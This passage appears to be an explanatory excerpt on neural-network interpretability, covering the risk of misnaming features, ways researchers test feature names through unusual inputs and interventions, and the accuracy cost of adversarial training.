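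Giving an entry the wrong name may be worse than leaving it unnamed, because the name makes people confident that they understand the entry. The inputs that activate an entry most may all be photographs of dogs, even if the entry also responds to a texture, background or pixel pattern that those photographs happen to share. Ordinary test pictures would not reveal that "dog" is the wrong name, for the same reason that they couldn't distinguish models A and B.

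Researchers can test a feature's name by using it to predict the feature's activity on unusual inputs, including perturbed ones. They can also change the activity and see whether the model's behaviour changes as the name implies, as Gurnee and colleagues did with Claude 3.5 Haiku's running count of characters. To estimate roughly how much an explanation leaves out, researchers can keep only the features they have named and measure how much of the model's behaviour disappears.

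Adversarial training may make a network's features easier to interpret by discouraging fragile ones, but it usually lowers accuracy. Where accuracy would fall too far, researchers may have to work with features that have no human name. Buckner suggests sorting such features into types and studying the properties of each type, which could help researchers decide which features to keep even if nobody can say what they look like.
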